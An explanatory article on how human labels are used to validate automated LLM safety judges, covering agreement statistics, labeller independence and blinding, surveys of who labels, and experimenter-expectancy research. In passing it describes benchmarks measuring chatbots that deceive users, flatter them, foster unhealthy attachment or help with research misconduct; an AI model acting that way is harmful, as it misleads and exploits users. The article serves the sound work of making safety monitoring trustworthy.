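# Independence of the humans who validate automated safety metrics

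## How human labels are used to validate a safety metric

An automated safety metric is a program or model that scores an AI system's outputs for safety without a person reading each one. Companies and researchers use these metrics to count how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, deceives a user or encourages a delusion, and to compare systems. Many of the metrics are judges, which are language models that receive an output with written instructions and return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) says this method is common in safety evaluation because its specifications are flexible, and mentions classifiers trained only for safety, such as Llama Guard, as the alternative.

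For most safety questions, human readers are the only available check on an automated judge. Researchers therefore have people label a sample of outputs and count how often the judge's verdicts match the labels. This comparison is called validation, or meta-evaluation in some papers. If the match is good, researchers usually trust the judge on outputs that nobody will read. Sometimes the labelers are the metric's developers, meaning anyone who designed it or has a stake in its acceptance, including co-authors. The agreement figure may then overstate how good the metric is.

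### One validation from start to finish

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. They started from a rubric, a set of written rules for what counts as unsafe. For example, a chatbot must not claim to have a body or a home, shower the user with unsolicited praise, or offer itself as a replacement for human company. They then assembled 969 opening messages, some taken directly from real conversations and the rest rewritten from them, and identified which of nine requirements each message might lead a model to break. This gave 3,147 checks per model. Each model answered every message once, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided for each check whether the answer broke the requirement.

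To validate the judge, the team recruited six annotators and gave each of them 30 answers, so that two people separately labelled each of 90 answers. The annotators and the judge answered the same yes-or-no question. The annotators' labels matched the judge's verdicts in 86.7% of 180 comparisons and matched each other in 88.9% of 90. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, which is the usual standard. The judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 76.7% to 93.3%, though some of that variation is chance, since each annotator labelled only 30 answers.

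In a second study of 180 new answers, spread evenly over the nine requirements, agreement was lower, at 82.2%. The judge was weaker on flattery, where the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time but with the judge only 70% of the time.

The benchmark's main results come from 91,263 verdicts by this judge. People labelled 270 answers across the two studies, or about one for every 338 verdicts. Huang and colleagues report that Grok-3 broke 67.3% of its checks and Grok-4.7 broke 13.8%. Both figures depend on the judge's verdicts, and the 270 labelled answers are readers' reason to trust them.

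### What the agreement figures measure

Suppose a developer validates a judge on 200 outputs. Human labelers mark 20 of them as unsafe. The judge flags 24, including 12 of those 20.

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Judge: safe | 8 | 168 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs that the judge and the human label the same way, (12 + 168) / 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of the outputs flagged by the judge that the human also labeled unsafe, 12 of 24, or 50%. Recall is the share of the outputs labeled unsafe by the human that the judge also flagged, 12 of 20, or 60%.

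Agreement of 90% doesn't show that the judge is good, because a program that labelled all 200 outputs "safe" would also score 90%. It would be right about the 180 safe outputs but miss every unsafe one, so its recall would be zero. When unsafe outputs are rare, the overall score depends mostly on the safe ones, where agreement is easy.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement that chance would produce, p<sub>e</sub>, if judge and human kept their own proportions of "unsafe" but handed the labels out at random:

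κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

In the example, both would label an output "unsafe" by chance in 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of cases and "safe" in 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.804 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / 0.196, or 0.49. The program that always prints "safe" has a kappa of 0. Papers often describe kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* had a kappa of 0.71 in the first study and 0.65 in the second, both "substantial" on this scale. These labels are conventions and don't indicate how many missed violations a safety team can accept.

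These scores depend on the mix of safe and unsafe outputs in the sample as well as on the judge. If the same judge, still catching 60% of unsafe outputs and clearing 93% of safe ones, labels 100 of each, raw agreement falls to about 77%, precision rises to about 90%, and kappa rises slightly to 0.53. Two published agreement rates are therefore hard to compare unless both papers report how common unsafe outputs were.

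*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the judge with higher raw agreement catches fewer violations. It compares two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and had a raw agreement of 85%, while the second caught only 57% but had a raw agreement of 90%. Labelling every output "safe" would have given 91.7%, higher than either judge. Kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, is also higher for the second judge, at 0.42 compared with 0.38 for the first.

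Their own proposal starts from the judge's usual purpose, which is to compare models. If a judge flags a share r of unsafe outputs and a share f of safe ones, a model whose true violation rate is x will have a measured rate of rx + f(1 − x). The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by r − f, which is known as Youden's J. For the judge in the table, J is 0.60 − 0.07, or 0.53, so two models that differ by ten percentage points would appear to differ by about five. Balanced accuracy, the average of r and 1 − f, is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

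Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, by being low when annotators almost always agree. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three annotators had a raw agreement of 97.6% on one group of sentence pairs, but their Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters) was 0.324. Nearly every correct answer was "same", so the agreement expected by chance was already very high. A minimum kappa would have excluded the cleanest items in that part of the study. It is probably safest to print all four counts or, failing that, raw agreement, kappa and the score of a constant judge side by side. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports the constant judge's score. Its own judge did no better, or barely better, on most kinds of label, and the paper calls the result negative.

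All of these statistics take the human labels as given. Precision, recall and balanced accuracy treat them as correct, and kappa treats them as a second rater's judgements. If something shifts the labels towards the judge's verdicts, raw agreement rises and the other figures generally rise too, but nothing in the table shows that the labels have shifted.

### Who labels, what they see, and whose rules they apply

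Whether the labels can be trusted depends on the labellers' independence, their blinding and the rubric, which papers tend to conflate. Independent labellers have no stake in the metric and did not help to build it. Blinded labellers cannot see information that might sway them, above all the judge's verdict and the name of the system that wrote the output. The rubric determines whose definition of "unsafe" the labellers apply.

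The word "independent" causes much of the confusion. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) validates a judge against "independent human annotations by two of the authors". The two annotators presumably worked without consulting the judge, but they had good reason to want it to do well.

Examples of labellers who are blinded but not independent are easy to find. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a study of software workflows, two authors labelled 100 items without seeing the judge's verdict, its rationale or the model behind each item. They balanced the sample, with 50 items the judge had passed and 50 it had failed, so that the rarity of one verdict would not distort kappa, which was 0.82. This careful blinding stopped the authors from copying the judge, but they could still decide doubtful cases the same way it did, because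 people who have spent months deciding what a valid workflow is apply that definition when they label.

Blinding can fail even when the annotator is independent of the project. For part of its validation, *AuthTrace* (2026), which concerns evidence retrieval, had an annotator mark "agree" or "disagree" on the judge's decisions, so the annotator saw each verdict before choosing a label. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety awareness, is a milder case. It reported 89.7% agreement on safety over 300 interactions, after a case-by-case inspection of disagreements. Because there were only two possible labels, anyone who knew that a case was a disagreement also knew which label the judge gave. In *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural norms, the annotators did not see the judges' labels, the experimental condition or the name of the model.

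Outside annotators may still judge items by the developer's own rubric. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, paid outside annotators and screened them for language. It gave them each item with its risk category and the relevant safety rule, and asked whether the item broke that rule. Their answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on model responses. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), which is not about safety, human raters were strictly blinded but worked from the exact prompt that the judge received.

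If the aim is to find out whether the judge applies the rules correctly, the labellers need the same rubric as the judge, and a labeller who disagrees with the rules only adds noise. But agreement under a shared rubric does not show whether the rules correctly identify what is harmful. If a rule wrongly excuses a certain kind of reply, the judge and a labeller who follows the rule will both excuse it, and their labels will count as a match.

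### Degrees of independence

Validation is least independent when a metric's developer does the labelling, alone or with co-authors. For *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool for generating tests of model behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) improved the judge's set-up by reading transcripts and correcting the failures they noticed. Once the set-up was final, they labelled 40 transcripts themselves. The best judge ranked these much as the team did, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be an identical order. The tool's published results cover 16 models and four behaviours, or 19,200 transcripts under the stated design. Finalising the set-up before labelling was a strength, because the 40 labels could not influence the judge's instructions. But the earlier corrections had already built the team's view of failure into the set-up. The team itself suggests that the two leading judges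 did well partly because it had refined the prompts using those models' mistakes.

A colleague who has had some involvement in the project but did not design the metric is somewhat more independent than its designer. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Two human raters applied seven criteria to 64 replies, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and settled their differences by discussion. The best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the agreed labels. The team gave raters and judges the same criteria, after revising the definitions wherever raters agreed poorly on practice cases. The team promises to use clinically trained raters with "no previous involvement in the project" in future work, which suggests that the present two had some.

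Contractors have no work of their own to defend, but they can learn the developer's view in training. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's procedure for a task about factual accuracy. Contractors were trained on gold-standard examples, then completed a pilot of 350 tasks and needed 80% accuracy to continue. This screens out careless people. If the developer of a safety metric wrote the gold standard, it would also exclude careful people who read the rubric differently, whose disagreement is the most important to record in a validation.

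Human labellers from outside the project may still work from the developer's instructions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) recruited three undergraduates who had no prior exposure to the study and were not told the paper's topic, but the researchers wrote their guidelines. Full separation also requires a labelling protocol written by someone else. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They used 20 existing datasets, which other people had labelled for other purposes, and gave the LLM judges the original labelling instructions where these survived, so that the judges worked from the labellers' definitions. Agreement on the safety datasets was very low, with GPT-4o reaching a kappa of 0.01 on one about medical safety and −0.24 on one about conversational safety. Independence does not fully explain these low scores, because these were 2024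 models, some refused to answer and had random labels substituted, and individual human raters reached only 0.27 against the pooled human label on the conversational set.

The way to test how much independence matters is to have outside labellers label the same items and check whether the metric scores lower. The judge's verdicts, the outputs and the statistic stay fixed, so only the source of the labels changes. Comparisons across papers cannot isolate this effect, because the task, the judge and the sample change along with the labeller. In the table of 200 outputs, suppose an outsider labels as safe four of the 12 that both the judge and the developer called unsafe, and labels as unsafe four that both had passed. Those eight changed labels would lower raw agreement from 90% to 86% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.29.

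*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how AI agents handle private information, has labels from both its authors and paid online workers on the same test items. It treats the authors' labels as the gold standard and scores the workers against them, rather than using the workers' labels to check the authors'.

A judge may agree less with outsiders' labels than with the developer's because the outsiders are tired or unfamiliar with the subject. Random mistakes reduce agreement with any judge, good or bad. But if the outsiders agree closely with one another and still disagree with the judge, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and it seems more likely that the developer's labels favored the judge.

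## Finding out who supplied the labels

A paper's abstract often gives a judge's agreement figure, but finding out whose labels the judge agreed with can take much longer. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing data or manipulating peer review. The abstract reports a kappa of 0.857 between the judge and human evaluation. The main text mentions "three human annotators" but doesn't specify whether they were students, contractors or the authors.

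### Where to look

Details of who supplied the labels are often in an appendix. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers on long-form text generation and noted where each one described its human evaluation. A fifth did so only in the appendix, and almost half split the description between the appendix and the main text. Where Huang and colleagues introduce the judge for *EUDAIMONIA*, their benchmark of unhealthy attachment to chatbots, they describe the human check in half a sentence and refer readers to Appendix F.

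Ethics statements are also worth reading, because authors use them to explain who had to read harmful text and on what terms. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measured the safety of chatbots in 12 South Asian languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The main text describes the labellers only as 18 bilingual annotators. The ethics section, at the end of the appendix, adds that they were employees and that the study had an internal review "at our organization". Both authors work at Oracle, so the labellers were apparently their colleagues.

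*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is an example from outside safety. The team used language models to extract facts from thousands of papers and compared the results with the readings of "11 NLP researchers" (NLP is natural language processing). According to the ethical statement, the annotators were either co-authors or students hired by their institutions, though the quoted description could suggest an outside panel. The acknowledgements list four further annotators by name.

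Payment is a weaker clue. Researchers are rarely paid extra to label items for their own papers, so a stated hourly rate suggests that at least some labellers came from outside the author list. It doesn't show that they were independent, since employees and research assistants are paid too. A missing rate means little, because only 29% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read mentioned payment.

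Plans for future work can also give something away, as in Reese and colleagues' promise to use uninvolved raters next time.

A system card, the safety report an AI company publishes with a new model, needs the same search. It often doesn't list individual authors, so "we" can mean anyone at the company. An employee who labels transcripts for another team's judge may have a stake in the company's results even if they had no part in building the judge.

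### Wording that leaves the labeller unidentified

Most descriptions give the labellers' qualifications but not their relation to the metric. The most common description is "expert annotators". Of the papers in which Mei and colleagues found any information about labellers' backgrounds, half had used people described as experts. A metric's designers can also be experts, and on a new safety topic they may be the first experts who come to mind.

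"We manually labelled" usually means that the authors did the labelling, but "we" sometimes includes assistants. If the paper gives no further detail, a reader can reasonably note the labellers as "probably authors". "Human-validated" and "human evaluation" mean only that people took part.

"Independently" normally means that the labellers did not confer with one another. Meguimtsop and colleagues use it this way when they write that they asked three annotators "to independently judge" a sample of responses. Their paper also has three authors, but this does not show that the authors were the annotators, since Mei and colleagues found that three was the most common number of labellers.

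Phrases such as "consensus labels" and "gold standard" leave open who settled the disagreements. In *IndicSafe*, a "senior reviewer" decided the final labels, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do not say who that was. Whoever has this role decides the doubtful items, where a preference for the judge's view can affect the labels most. If a developer has it, labels from hired annotators become partly the developer's own. Only about 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

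A high agreement figure may also involve no people. Meguimtsop and colleagues report a kappa of 0.942 between their two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, over 20,548 responses. Huang and colleagues found that replacing their judge with either of two others left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. These checks are useful for testing whether a result depends on one model, but they can't show that any of the judges is right, because judges may make the same mistakes.

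A paper can identify its labellers in a few words, though many longer descriptions of human evaluations leave this out. Mei and colleagues use their own study to write a model paragraph for describing a human evaluation. In it, they say that the five annotators "are also authors of this paper".

### What to record

Notes are easier to compare if they cover the same points for every paper. The notes below cover those points for *IndicSafe* and show where each answer appears.

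| Question | Answer for *IndicSafe* | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled? | 18 bilingual annotators, who were employees | Main text; ethics appendix |
| Did they do other work on the project? | Not stated; 18 native speakers and reviewers also translated and checked the prompts | Dataset section |
| Who settled disagreements? | A senior reviewer, not identified | Main text |
| How many items? | 3,000 of 60,000 outputs; more than one person labelled some of them, but the number is not stated | Main text |
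| Whose rules? | The developers'; the guidelines mirror the judge's prompt | Main text; appendix |
| What could the labellers see? | The prompt, its language, the response and a column for the model's name | Appendix |
| Were they blinded? | Not stated | – |
| What was the agreement? | Kappa of 0.64 with the judge and 0.67 among annotators | Main text |

The second row is there because a labeller may have helped to build the thing under test. *IndicSafe* reports that 18 people prepared the translations and 18 labelled the outputs, and they may be the same people. Someone who has spent weeks on a benchmark has some reason to want it to work, although translating prompts is different from designing a judge.

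The number of labelled items can also hide how few people labelled each part of the dataset. If 3,000 outputs and 18 annotators were spread evenly over 12 languages, each language would have 250 outputs and an average of 1.5 annotators. Some annotators may have handled several languages, but one person could still have supplied most of the human labels in a language. The kappas for single languages, which range from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, may therefore partly reflect that person's habits.

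Comparing the judge's prompt with the labellers' guidelines is useful when a paper prints both. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe theirs as matching, and the definitions are close. But the guidelines also include an instruction to choose "unsafe" when a response feels 60/40 unsafe, which the judge's prompt lacks. This difference would tend to lower the agreement figure, so it is no reason to suspect that the figure is too high.

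Many papers contain more than one labelling task, and each needs its own entry so that the groups of annotators aren't confused. Huang and colleagues, for example, used six annotators to check their judge and had seven try to distinguish real user messages from rewritten ones. Only the first task tests whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

The entry should also record where a dataset's built-in labels came from. In *EUDAIMONIA*, most came from Claude Opus 4.6, which served as the judge. Three older chatbots answered each opening message, and the judge decided which requirements their answers broke. Any requirement that at least one of them broke became a check for that message. The same judge scored the 26 models under test. The authors removed unsuitable messages by hand, but human opinions about what counts as a violation entered mainly through the rubric and the validation study.

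If a paper omits a detail about its labellers, the right entry is "not stated". Assuming either that the authors did the labelling or that the labellers were independent would misjudge some papers. A reader who needs the answer to make a decision can ask the corresponding author.

### How often papers identify their labellers

Three surveys from 2026 give some idea of how often this search succeeds. All cover conference papers on language technology, and none is specifically about safety.

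Mei and colleagues did the most careful reading. From 9,172 papers at five conferences held between 2023 and 2025, they used keywords and a vote among three language models to find 1,891 that used human readers to evaluate long generated texts. They selected 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, to read by hand, and 284 met the criteria. Safety and jailbreaking was one of the largest topics, with 26 papers. Five coders divided up the papers and checked each one for 20 pieces of information that another team would need to repeat the evaluation. They gave credit for any information on a point, however thin, but the median paper supplied only seven of the 20.

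Of the 284 papers, 29% gave no demographic information about the labellers, and 65% did not say what platform the labellers came from. Among the papers that gave some demographic information, 31% had used students and 13% had used the paper's own authors. Papers known to have used their own authors therefore make up about 9% of the whole sample, but the true share may be higher. It would be 38% if every paper that gave no demographic information had also used its authors. It could be higher still, since a paper that reported only its labellers' education may have used authors without saying so.

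The team measured agreement between coders on only five papers. The three contributing coders matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. If a paper described several human evaluations, the coders recorded only the first. The check of an automated judge may well come later in a paper, after the main results or in an appendix, so this rule could have missed the people whose labels were used to validate the judge.

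Mei and colleagues checked whether papers that validate a judge describe their labellers better than other papers do, and found no obvious improvement. They also estimated how often people and a language model rated the same qualities. At EMNLP, a large conference, the share was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. A language model read the papers for this estimate and answered the question correctly in only 76% of test cases, so some of the variation may be error.

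*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered far more papers by using a language model as the main reader. The team searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "annotator". Gemini 3.1 Pro then extracted details of each labelling task, which gave 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. The team counted tasks separately, so a paper's second or third human study could also be included.

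An appendix breaks the tasks down by who did the labelling:

| Source of labellers | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Other named group, such as students, experts, hired assistants or colleagues | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Authors | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Mixed | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Not reported | 13.1% | 8.3% |

The share of tasks that authors labelled rose by more than half between the two periods but remained small. The growth of the "other" group, which accounts for over half of the recent tasks, matters more for independence because the group can include both a hired student with no link to the project and a colleague from the next office. Some of these people were probably close to the authors. In the later period, 15.3% of tasks used unpaid labellers, a category that includes authors under the survey's rules. Excluding authors leaves about five percentage points,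 which must be tasks labelled by unpaid volunteers, students or colleagues.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also scored how well each task was documented. The score is the number of details a paper reports divided by the number that apply to the task, so a study with a single labeller isn't marked down for omitting an agreement figure. Throughout the period, tasks that created a dataset scored higher than tasks that evaluated a model's output, and a regression that allowed for the year of publication gave the same result. Papers on evaluation tasks more often omitted how the labellers were recruited, paid and trained. Scores rose more slowly after 2022, when the field introduced a checklist for responsible reporting.

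The survey has no category for validating a judge and does not split the author share by purpose. It suggests that papers evaluating models may often use their own authors as labellers without saying so, which would put the true share for such tasks above 10.5%. Some evidence points the other way for safety, since papers on subjective and social topics, including toxicity, bias and hate speech, used authors as labellers less often than the rest.

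These percentages are approximate, because the source of the labellers was among the hardest details to extract. Human readers coded a test set of 72 tasks from 41 papers and discussed their answers until they agreed. Gemini chose the right source for about 59% of these tasks. Two trained readers working separately agreed only 66% of the time, which suggests that the papers often don't make clear who did the labelling. The change from 6.7% to 10.5% could therefore come partly from extraction errors or from papers reporting the source more openly.

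The selection of papers probably makes the field look better than it is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts, so they found papers that mention their human labels prominently. They acknowledge that their reporting rates may be optimistic for this reason. The search could easily have missed a paper that mentions validating its judge only in an appendix.

Yang and colleagues examined whether researchers had checked the judge against people at all. They analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Over the whole period, 679 papers used such a judge, 433 of these also had a human evaluation, and 254 compared the two.

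Yang and colleagues stress in their abstract that fewer than 8% of papers validated a judge. That percentage is correct, but it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to validate. Among the 679 that used one, 37.4% checked it against people, which is still low. The share for 2025 alone was about 35%, since 16% of that year's papers reported such a check and 46% used a judge. Some papers that reported no check may have relied on another team's published validation.

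The 179 papers that used both a judge and a human evaluation but didn't compare them are harder to explain. In 76.3% of them, people and the judge had rated at least one quality in common, so a comparison was probably possible. The authors may have lacked space or interest. But if some of them made the comparison, saw a poor result and left it out, then published agreement figures are too high on average, no matter who did the labelling. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct.

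Yang and colleagues also used language models to read the papers. The models' answers about whether a comparison existed matched those of human readers for 88.9% of 90 papers. In work on dialogue, Yang and colleagues found that judges rated qualities such as helpfulness and non-toxicity, which human evaluations tended to neglect. This suggests human labels may be scarcer for safety than for fluency or coherence.

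None of the three surveys reports the most relevant number, the share of judge validations that rest on the developers' own labels. Yang and colleagues counted validations without recording who labelled. The other two recorded who labelled but gave no separate figures for validation. Their estimates of about 9% and 10.5% are close, but the surveys drew on many of the same conferences, so they aren't independent confirmation. The figure of around one in ten is best read as the share of human labelling in which authors say they took part. The true share for judge validation is probably higher, since a sample of 50 or 100 outputs is small enough for authors to label in a day or two, but this is a guess. None of the surveys covers system cards or company blog posts.

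### Labelling arrangements in five safety evaluations

The table below shows the arrangements in five safety evaluations from 2025 and 2026. The evaluations are not a random sample, so the table can't show how common any arrangement is. All the kappas in the last column are Cohen's.

| Evaluation | Who labelled | Items labelled | Whose rules | How they worked | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
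| *Bloom* (Anthropic) | The developers | 40 transcripts | The developers' | After the judge's set-up was final | Rank correlation 0.86 |
| Reese and colleagues' psychosis judge | Two raters, apparently with some earlier involvement | 64 replies | The developers' seven criteria | Practice cases first; differences settled by discussion | Kappa 0.75 |
| *IndicSafe* | 18 employees | 3,000 outputs | The developers' | Model's name on the labelling sheet; blinding not stated | Kappa 0.64 |
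| *SciIntBench* | Three annotators, whom the main text does not identify | 1,000 responses | The developers' | "Independently" | Kappa 0.857 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Six recruited annotators | 90 answers, then 180 | The developers', after outside consultation | Two people per answer in the first study, working separately | Kappa 0.71, then 0.65 |

The labellers differ a good deal from row to row, but the developers wrote the rules in all five. *EUDAIMONIA* went furthest in seeking other views. Huang and colleagues wrote their design code after listening sessions with psychologists and consultations with trust-and-safety practitioners, who handle harmful content and conduct at technology companies. Meguimtsop and colleagues based their scenarios on published norms of research conduct, but still had to decide for themselves what counts as a refusal.

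Ranking the five judges by their kappas would be a mistake. *SciIntBench* has the highest, but its main question was whether a model had refused a request or complied, which people find fairly easy to answer. Its human annotators agreed with one another at kappas between 0.852 and 0.894. *IndicSafe* asked for one of four labels, including "ambiguous", in 12 languages, and its annotators reached only 0.67 among themselves. In both studies the judge did about as well as a human labeller, so the gap of more than 0.2 between the two headline kappas probably reflects the questions more than the judges or the independence of the labellers.

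Checking whether a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another allows for human disagreement, but it can mislead when all the people work at the same organization. Colleagues who share an idea of what is unsafe will agree with one another and with a judge whose prompt expresses that idea. Both agreement rates then rise, and the judge still appears to match human performance.

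A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either. The 3,000 outputs behind *IndicSafe* leave very little room for chance, unlike the 40 transcripts behind *Bloom*. But if *IndicSafe*'s annotators shared a leaning towards the judge's view of borderline replies, labelling another 3,000 would only measure the same inflated agreement more precisely. Their labelling sheet also had a column for the name of the model that wrote each response, while the judge's printed prompt mentions only the user's prompt and the response. An annotator who already thought one of the ten models was careless could have let that opinion influence a close decision.

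## Judging whether expectation could have shifted the labels

People who expect a result tend to obtain or record it without intending to, which psychologists call experimenter expectancy. A developer who labels outputs to validate a judge usually expects the judge to do well, so even an honest and careful developer's labels might drift towards the judge's verdicts. How likely this is depends on how expectation affects results, because much of the best-known evidence concerns an effect that cannot happen with finished text.

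### Changing the subject or changing the record

Expectation can change what a subject does, or it can change only what the observer writes down. *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) describes a famous example of the first. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse did worse when it wore blinders or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners leaned forward while they waited and straightened up as the right number approached, and the horse stopped tapping when they straightened. Their expectation changed the number of taps, and anyone counting the taps would have counted correctly.

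The French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered "N rays". At a public demonstration, his assistant announced readings of how an aluminium prism bent the rays, although a visiting physicist, R. W. Wood, had secretly removed the prism in the dark. The assistant's beliefs could not affect the apparatus, so the error lay entirely in what the assistant saw and reported.

Expectation can affect how a labeller reads a chatbot's answer and which label they choose, but not the answer itself. This is the same kind of observer bias that can affect readings of Blondlot's apparatus.

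A developer who briefs hired labellers can influence them, because they can pick up what the developer wants. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, warn of this in human evaluations of generated text. Their text-generation examples are hypothetical, but they cite an experiment by Dell and colleagues on interactive systems. Participants who knew which system the interviewer had developed tended to say they preferred it, even when it was worse.

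### Rosenthal's experiments

In the best-known expectancy experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963, 12 psychology students taught rats to run a maze. Each student received five ordinary rats, assigned at random. The researchers told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats described as good at mazes learned significantly better. A second experiment, at Ohio State University, had the same outcome with rats in a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal learns to work a device for a reward.

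Later biologists often cite the maze experiment as evidence of observer bias, for example in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015). But Rosnow and Rosenthal found no sign that the students had falsified their results, and concluded that the rats really had behaved differently, presumably because the students treated them differently. Students who falsified nothing could still have made honest scoring mistakes. If Rosnow and Rosenthal are right, though, the rats were responding to the people handling them, as Clever Hans responded to his questioners, and the experiment is no evidence about labelling text, which can't respond to the labeller.

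Rosenthal and Fode's photograph experiment is closer to a safety validation. Students showed people photographs of faces and asked them to rate how far the person pictured had recently succeeded or failed, from −10 to +10. Earlier raters had found the faces neutral on average. Students who expected an average rating of +5 obtained +4.05, while those who expected −5 obtained −0.95 (Chow, 1994, *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*).

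The photographs were fixed, as a chatbot's answer is, but the people rating them had not been told what to expect and seem to have picked up the expectation from the students running the experiment. Rosnow and Rosenthal report that a screen between experimenter and rater halved the effect in experiments of this type, and that recordings of the experimenters' voices were enough to produce it in new raters. In a safety validation, the raters correspond to hired labellers and the students to whoever briefs them. The experiment has no counterpart to a developer who labels alone.

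*Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) reviewed the first 345 studies of these effects. The table shows the results by research area, as Rosnow and Rosenthal report them. The effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Research area | Studies with a significant result in the predicted direction | Mean effect size (d) |
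|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Person perception | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Psychophysical judgements | 43% | 1.05 |
| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |
| Median | 39% | 0.70 |

If expectation had no effect, about 5% of studies would have reached significance by chance. The largest effect is in animal learning, where a subject's behaviour can change. Studies with specific safeguards against cheating or recording errors had a median d of 0.48. Because these were different studies from the rest, the drop from 0.70 doesn't precisely measure how much recording errors contributed. But it suggests that most of the effect came from influence on the subject, which can't happen when the subject is fixed text.

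### Failed replications and other objections

In the late 1960s, T. X. Barber and others ran several replications of the photograph experiment, and most found no significant effect. Rosenthal replied that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, and that the studies taken together were still evidence of one. Holtz (2021), who describes this dispute in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*, adds that the effect was probably smaller than in the first experiments.

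Rosenthal was right about significance, but pooling studies can mislead if the failures stay unpublished. Rosnow and Rosenthal calculate that it would take more than 65,000 missing studies with null results to make the combined result of the 345 barely significant. That is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't settle how large it is. Their figures for doctoral dissertations are more informative about size, because students are less likely to abandon a dissertation when the result is disappointing. The median d was 0.38 in dissertations and 0.82 in all other studies. The published effect may therefore be about twice the true size, although dissertations may differ from journal articles in other ways.

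Chow objects to the design of Rosenthal and Fode's study, arguing that their students were taking a measurement rather than running an experiment because they collected ratings under a single condition. Chow therefore had 20 students run a comparison using 24 photographs of smiling faces and 24 of sad ones. The students collected ratings from 146 people, who rated the smiling faces higher than the sad ones by 4.06 points when the student expected an average of +5, by 4.21 points when the student expected zero, and by 3.33 points when the student expected −5. The differences between these three figures were not significant.

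Chow's argument about design should do little to reassure a developer, because labelling outputs is a measurement, and Chow accepts that people with different information may obtain different measurements. The null result matters more. Chow mentions, as a possible defence of Rosenthal, that neutral faces are ambiguous in a way that smiling and sad faces are not. If so, expectation would affect the labels of borderline outputs and hardly affect those of clear ones. But Chow did not test neutral faces alongside the others, and with only six or seven students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

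Simple recording errors are a minor worry. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, cite a finding that two-thirds of the recording errors in several psychological studies favoured the observer's hypothesis. The finding shows which way the errors leaned, but not how common they were. If a labeller entered three of 200 labels wrongly, with two errors favouring the judge and one going against it, raw agreement would rise by only half a percentage point.

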